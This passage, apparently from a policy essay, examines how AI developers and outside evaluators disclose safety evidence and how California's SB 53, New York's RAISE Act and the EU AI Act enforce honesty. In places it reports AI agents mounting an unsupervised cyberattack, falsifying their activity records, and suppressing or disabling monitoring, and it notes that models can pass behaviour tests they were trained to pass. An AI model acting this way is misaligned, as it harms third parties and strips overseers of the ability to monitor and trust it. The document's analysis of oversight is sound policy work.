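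Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on each of these, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested but only 0.35 on access and 0.15 on selection and payment. Only three reports included anything about selection or payment, and developers had written all three. The seven reports from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute) all scored 0 on selection and payment, so readers could not tell from them whether the evaluators had anything embarrassing to disclose.

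The scores measure only what a report discloses, so an evaluator could earn full marks for review by saying that nobody had reviewed its work and explaining why. METR has since become much more open, and its account of the terms at OpenAI was more detailed than most audit cards would be.

A partial card for two of Anthropic's evaluators might look like this:

| Question | METR | Faculty |
|---|---|---|
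| Who chose the evaluator? | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Who pays for the work? | METR's donors | Anthropic, for now |
| What else does the evaluator gain? | Free use of developers' models | Its parent company earns money by helping firms adopt Claude |
| What can it see? | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, with three exceptions | Access like an employee's is planned, but the details were unsettled in September |
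| Who controls publication? | METR, subject to redactions | Anthropic gives it more limited rights than METR |

A card like this costs little to produce and reveals no trade secrets. But it doesn't remove the conflict of interest, and the coin-jar experiments suggest that disclosing a conflict can make advisors exaggerate more without making listeners cautious enough to offset it. The card would probably help experts and journalists who compare several evaluators more than it would help someone reading a single report.

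### Evidence before verification

Ajeya Cotra of METR, who co-wrote the Hugging Face report, thinks much of the talk about auditing is premature. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, and that no developer's public claims cover all the important questions. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model can score well on a test of its behaviour because training taught it to pass such tests.

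An auditor who "verified" a claim of this kind would lend authority to a sentence with no precise meaning. Cotra instead wants outside evaluators to behave more like scientists by forming hypotheses about the risks, finding ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but they could judge the difficult questions themselves.

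She expects three benefits. First, developers could learn from each other's safety work. They find it hard to share this work privately for social and legal reasons, and system cards describe it in too little detail to copy. Second, scientists outside the industry could help set safety standards. They would probably favour more caution, because they would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else but have less to gain from moving fast. Third, the public could judge the evaluators. A friendly evaluator can easily write "we found the risk acceptable", but would find it much harder to publish weak evidence without other experts noticing.

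The last benefit is AI's closest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat readings, and it doesn't require a regulator. It also counters the suspicion that Cotra is promoting the kind of work her employer, METR, does, since her standard would expose METR's mistakes along with everyone else's.

Cotra concedes evaluators can't publish everything. The Hugging Face team withheld the prompts and code it used to analyse the agents' records. She still thinks a careful reader can interpret that report about as well as she can. This is somewhat optimistic, because readers saw a few dozen excerpts that the team had picked from about 1,300 transcripts. They could check how the team interpreted the excerpts but not whether it had picked the right ones.

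The case for formal audits is stronger when a developer's promise is precise. OpenAI says it trains its most capable models without live internet access. An auditor can inspect the network and report whether that is true. Publishing the evidence would be worse than trusting the auditor, because a map of the network would help anyone trying to break in. Similarly, an auditor can check whether Anthropic's filters are on, while publishing how they work would help people evade them. Brundage and colleagues argue more generally that many details relevant to safety are rightly confidential and need an expert to interpret, so openness alone can't justify trust. Illinois has already passed the first state law requiring yearly independent audits of advanced models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

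The two approaches therefore suit different claims. Checking that "the filters are on" requires access, while judging whether "the risk from our models is low" requires evidence that many experts can debate, and Cotra is right that a certificate would add little there. As more evidence becomes public, some vague claims may become precise enough to audit. Auditors are also more useful if they publish their reasoning, so developers have no good reason to offer one approach as a substitute for the other.

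### Good and bad reasons for secrecy

METR's November report on Anthropic shows the two aims conflicting. METR studied internal data for about eleven weeks, but Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could publish about the speed-up it found.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would harm Anthropic commercially and give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR.

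The second reason is a good one if Anthropic's methods would speed up its competitors. It is also very convenient, because a company trying to protect its profits by staying ahead would remove the same text as one trying to slow everyone down for safety. It justifies hiding the methods better than hiding the size of the effect, although a detailed enough estimate might reveal something about the method.

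Readers can't settle whether Anthropic's redactions are justified, but METR can help judge them because it has seen what was removed, as it did in its earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR's judgment is more credible than Anthropic's because its only incentive to hide bad news is to keep the goodwill it needs to be invited back.

A developer could reduce that dependence by promising several years of access in advance, on terms it can't change after a critical report. It could also let someone else rule on disputed redactions. Under the present terms, METR can complain publicly about a redaction, but no outsider can overrule it.

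## What the law requires and how it can be enforced

Most outside checks described so far depend on a developer's consent. Anthropic can end METR's access, and a company that ignores the White House accord breaks only a voluntary promise. But since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish some of their safety reasoning and has banned them from misleading people about catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, and the European Union has been able to fine developers since August.

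### What developers must publish in California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A model trained with fewer operations falls outside the law, however dangerous it is. By 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change these definitions.

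A large developer must write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, uses outside assessors, protects its models from theft and manages risk from models that only employees use. The law doesn't set a minimum standard for any of them, so a company that described a weak approach honestly would probably comply.

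The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a model must give expert-level help with weapons, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or escape control. When assessing this risk, developers can leave out information that people could easily find elsewhere, unless the other source is an AI model. They therefore can't dismiss a risk because a competitor's chatbot provides the same information, as some of their own marginal-risk clauses would allow.

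When a large developer releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can do this in a system card. Because the law requires only summaries, a developer can comply without giving the details that readers need to check a test.

A developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The law doesn't explicitly require the list of changes that Zhu proposes.

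### What only the state sees

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, an earlier version of the bill would have made the assessments public.

Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the office will publish a yearly summary without company names.

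The definition of a critical incident is narrow. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the Hugging Face attack didn't meet the reporting threshold. It was a cyberattack without human supervision, but it didn't kill anyone or cause $1 billion of damage. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, but only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". About 7% of the agents had falsified parts of their activity records, which might meet the first condition but not necessarily the second. The second condition leaves a lot to judgement, and the developer judges first, when it decides whether to report.

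### False statements, redactions and fines

SB 53 forbids "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions are required, so executives who convinced themselves of an unreasonable conclusion could still have broken the law.

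Such a case could be difficult to win. METR called Anthropic's miscount in its staff survey a significant problem but still agreed with the company's conclusion. A court would have to decide whether such an error was important enough to mislead readers and whether the company's counting method was reasonable.

Developers may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Investigators can then compare the full text with the public version, which is useful if a former employee raises a concern long after publication.

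Only the attorney general can sue for fines, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. Legislators had cut the maximum from $10 million. The law also forbids smaller frontier developers to mislead people about catastrophic risk, but the section on fines covers only large developers.

A $1 million fine gives a large company little extra reason to be honest. In the earlier example, a false claim earned a developer $50 million and exposure cost it $400 million in sales, so honesty was more profitable if the chance of exposure was above 12.5%. Adding the fine lowers that threshold only to about 12.47%. The law probably deters false claims more through investigations, which can uncover documents that damage the company's reputation.

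### Employees who report a danger

A false safety report is much easier to expose if someone inside the company can safely tell the authorities. SB 53 protects employees who report their company with reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. An employee who saw an internal assessment that contradicted the published one could therefore report it to the attorney general.

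If the employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and update the employee each month on the investigation.

These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Legislators removed contractors from the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments like this one for narrowing who qualifies. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations.

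SB 53 also protects employees only when they report to certain recipients, including the attorney general, federal authorities, and managers and colleagues with the power to investigate. Journalists and outside evaluators are not on the list, so the law would not have protected Tomek Korbak's conversations with METR. If the three researchers OpenAI dismissed had taken their concerns to the attorney general, punishing them for it would have been much riskier for the company.

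### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators. Transformer's *We’re in the dumbest timeline* reported that she had proposed replacing its text with the wording of California's SB 53, and the amended act largely follows that law. Its main additions are a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Unlike California and New York, Illinois requires yearly audits.

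The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties, and developers can show that they comply through a voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses this risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show its compliance in another way.

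| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Public documents | Framework, and risk summaries at release | Similar to California | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |
| Confidential documents | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | Similar to California | Full framework, model reports and incident reports |
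| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Developers who sign the Code's safety chapter send a model report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, normally before they release the model. They must explain in detail why they consider the risk acceptable, how much safety margin they allowed, and under what foreseeable conditions their argument would fail. They must also describe how they decided to go ahead. Reed and colleagues found that no system card in their study stated what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. Signatories must give the AI Office similar information when they describe how their argument could fail, but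 the public may never see it.

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents and test models itself, and the Commission can have a dangerous model restricted or withdrawn. Developers can also be fined for giving the office misleading information in response to a formal request. For a developer with $20 billion in sales, the maximum fine would be $600 million. If exposure led to that fine as well as the $400 million in lost sales from the earlier example, honesty would be the better choice whenever the chance of exposure was above 5%.

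Confidential reports can help the public indirectly, because a developer that has given a regulator a frank account takes a risk if it publishes a rosier one. But this works only if the regulator compares the two and acts on the differences. Outsiders can't easily check whether it does. The AI Office has had its new powers for only four months.

### How enforcement has gone

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking both the law and the company's own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's defence depended on its claim that the model could not work autonomously for long periods. It based that claim on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, and conceded that it had no definitive way to measure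 the ability.

The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model already led the world on tests of autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity in the framework before the release. OpenAI gave its interpretation of the framework in the safety report that came with the model. The attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation, and no fine under SB 53 had become public by early December.

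Developers benefit from vague promises in disputes like this. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 contains no such rule for safety frameworks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thought the alleged violation especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. In his view, a company mainly has to choose its own plan, be honest about it, and follow it until the company changes it.

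The Hugging Face attack drew a much stronger response. On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published a letter from several states criticising OpenAI for failing to confirm that its test environment was really isolated. Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal demand for information. California served one on 30 September. Singh also reported in *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers over dangers to consumers.

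On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he called the company's safety promises deceptive and asked the court to make it change its practices and give up any resulting profits. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem every major AI developer had identified, and cited the detailed reports it had published since the hack. No court has yet tested either side's claims.

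CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* says the suit is based on public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law, both much older than SB 53. The largest case so far therefore relies on general laws, and it concerns an attack that the state had said fell below SB 53's reporting threshold.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a study of how California is carrying out SB 53. Scott Singer was the lead writer. Under the law, the state trusts companies to choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and it checks their claims. The study argues that the state still has to settle which companies the law should cover, how detailed frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. It recommends stronger arrangements for evaluating models and more reporting of serious incidents.

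California has so far relied more on trusting AI developers than on verifying what they say. SB 53 doesn't require independent audits, and Scott Wiener, who wrote it, expects that they might return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Hirst and Hossain note in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the attorney general's office plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", for whom it will be competing with AI companies. One of the Carnegie study's writers has since joined Anthropic, one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, and only one of the writers has gone to the state office that receives incident reports.

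### Deceptive claims to consumers

Consumer-protection law lets a government sue over a safety claim without a special AI law. Under the FTC's standard test, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. The government usually doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

Florida used this route in June 2026, when it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT. Fortune (2026) reported that the state's attorney general said the company had suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users about the product's dangers. PPC Land (2026) lists deceptive trade practices and fraudulent misrepresentation among the claims, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. By November, at least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm to children or dangerous advice to adults. OpenAI says it has built protections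 for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

California is seeking $2,500 per violation in its own suit, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation is 400 times as large. But courts can count each deceptive communication as a separate violation, so the total can be very large. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties in a case about Johnson & Johnson's pelvic mesh implants.

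This kind of law works better for everyday claims than for claims about catastrophe. A parent choosing a chatbot will care whether its filters work for children. Few customers choose one based on the chance that an unreleased model will escape, so a company could argue that a false statement about that chance didn't affect their decisions. The public nuisance claim against OpenAI avoids this problem because it concerns what the company did, regardless of what it told its customers.

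### Statements to investors

Investors have more reason to care about a catastrophe, since it could make their shares worthless. American securities law has long applied to Google and Meta, and it became much more important for Anthropic when its shares began trading on 19 November.

A company that offers shares to the public must file a registration statement describing its business and the main risks. If the statement contains an important falsehood, or leaves out something needed to keep it from being misleading, buyers can sue without proving that the company meant to deceive them. For statements made elsewhere, which could include system cards, investors generally have to prove that the company lied or was reckless, and that the statement mattered to the share price.

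These suits can put far more money at stake than SB 53. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* reported in May 2026 that investors valued Anthropic at $900 billion. If a false safety claim came to light and the shares of a company that size fell by 5%, shareholders would lose $45 billion. They usually recover only a fraction of such losses, but they can sue without waiting for an attorney general to act.

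A share offering also gives a developer a reason to publish more warnings. Once a company is public, careful warnings can protect it from lawsuits over its forecasts, although that protection doesn't cover the initial offering. A warning in a prospectus is therefore weaker evidence of danger than the same warning in a voluntary risk report.

A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that even a warning can mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as a hypothetical risk. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had told investors that security failures might harm its business when it already knew about a flaw that had exposed users' data. By the court's reasoning, an AI developer could mislead investors by warning that its models might break out of a test when it knows they already have.

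Under securities law, a developer takes on more legal risk by publishing an exact result than by saying nothing or making a vague claim. In 2024, the Supreme Court ruled that the main antifraud rule for securities covers an omission only if it makes something the company said misleading. Courts also tend to dismiss suits over general boasts such as "robust safeguards", because reasonable investors don't rely on such claims.

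### Whether liability makes developers vaguer

In 1994, the accounting researcher Douglas Skinner found that companies disclosed about a quarter of large earnings disappointments early, compared with less than a tenth of other earnings news. But they usually gave good news as a figure or range and bad news in general terms. Skinner thought companies gave the early warnings partly because they feared lawsuits. If he was right, liability can make companies both more forthcoming and vaguer.

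Later studies disagree about the overall effect. Joel Houston and colleagues found in 2019 that companies published fewer forecasts after court rulings made them harder to sue, which suggests that the threat of lawsuits had encouraged disclosure. Thomas Bourveau and colleagues found the opposite in 2018 for a different kind of lawsuit, brought by shareholders on the company's behalf. And investors learn the true earnings within months, while a false estimate of catastrophic risk could go undetected for decades.

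There is less evidence from AI. Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and xAI replaced its numerical limit on lying with a general one in June 2026. A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has an obvious reason to promise less, but developers were already loosening their frameworks before the law existed, and Anthropic gave other reasons for rewriting its framework.

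Developers can also keep their legally required document separate from their more ambitious promises. Anthropic has a compliance document as well as its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI has the *Frontier Governance Framework* as well as the *Preparedness Framework*. This separation could be a sensible way to organise different duties, but it could also make it harder to argue that a promise in the voluntary document is legally binding.

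California's suit shows how a developer's candour can be used against it. Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. Other developers may conclude that they should admit less. But the admission helps to prove deception only because OpenAI had earlier made reassuring promises, so developers could also protect themselves by making fewer such promises. Readers would lose little, because such promises are weak evidence.

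SB 53's exception for good-faith, reasonable statements should reduce the pressure to be vague, because a developer can publish an honest estimate that later proves wrong without breaking the law. But a lawyer may still prefer to describe a risk as "low" rather than "1 in 10,000", so liability alone is unlikely to produce precise documents. Legislators can get more precision by specifying what a document must contain, such as the number of test runs, the result that would have changed the company's conclusion, and every material change to its framework.

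### The case for going beyond disclosure

Anthropic supported the California, New York and Illinois laws, but by June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought transparency was no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that transparency was the right policy while the risks were unclear, because detailed rules might have imposed pointless work and missed the real dangers. He thinks the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview have since removed that uncertainty. He compares advanced models to aircraft, which a regulator can ground.

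Amodei proposes compulsory outside testing for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Anthropic, his company, might benefit if the rules burdened its competitors more, but the government could also block Anthropic's models. His proposal also addresses a gap in SB 53, which lets a developer honestly report a serious danger and release the model anyway.

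Members of Congress have proposed similar powers. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and would have government-licensed organisations assess developers' practices. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares a revised version with two newer proposals. None of the three has become law, but all would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

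| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before the release of an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Puts government evaluators inside companies and makes developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm third parties |

The SAFE AI Act would do the most to reduce the importance of what developers say. It would make companies liable for the harm their models cause, however carefully they word their system cards, and it would let government evaluators assess models without the developer's invitation. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

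The fiercest dispute over the earlier federal plans was about state laws. A draft released in June would have overridden, for three years, state rules on how companies develop AI. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, quickly challenged that provision. Saxena (2026) writes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the provision would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. All three proposals in Transformer's comparison would leave stronger state laws in place.

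Other opponents object to strict regulation itself. President Trump has said it would drive the industry into "oblivion and bankruptcy" and called the idea that AI will destroy the world a hoax. A more careful objection is that regulators know less about the technology than the companies do. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

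That is a good argument against writing detailed technical rules into law, but a weaker one against a power to block releases, which a regulator could use case by case as the evidence changed. A government could use that power to punish a company it disliked or favour one it liked, so Amodei wants to limit it to the four named risks and add protection against arbitrary decisions. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for each decision would help, because readers could then compare its account of a model with the developer's.
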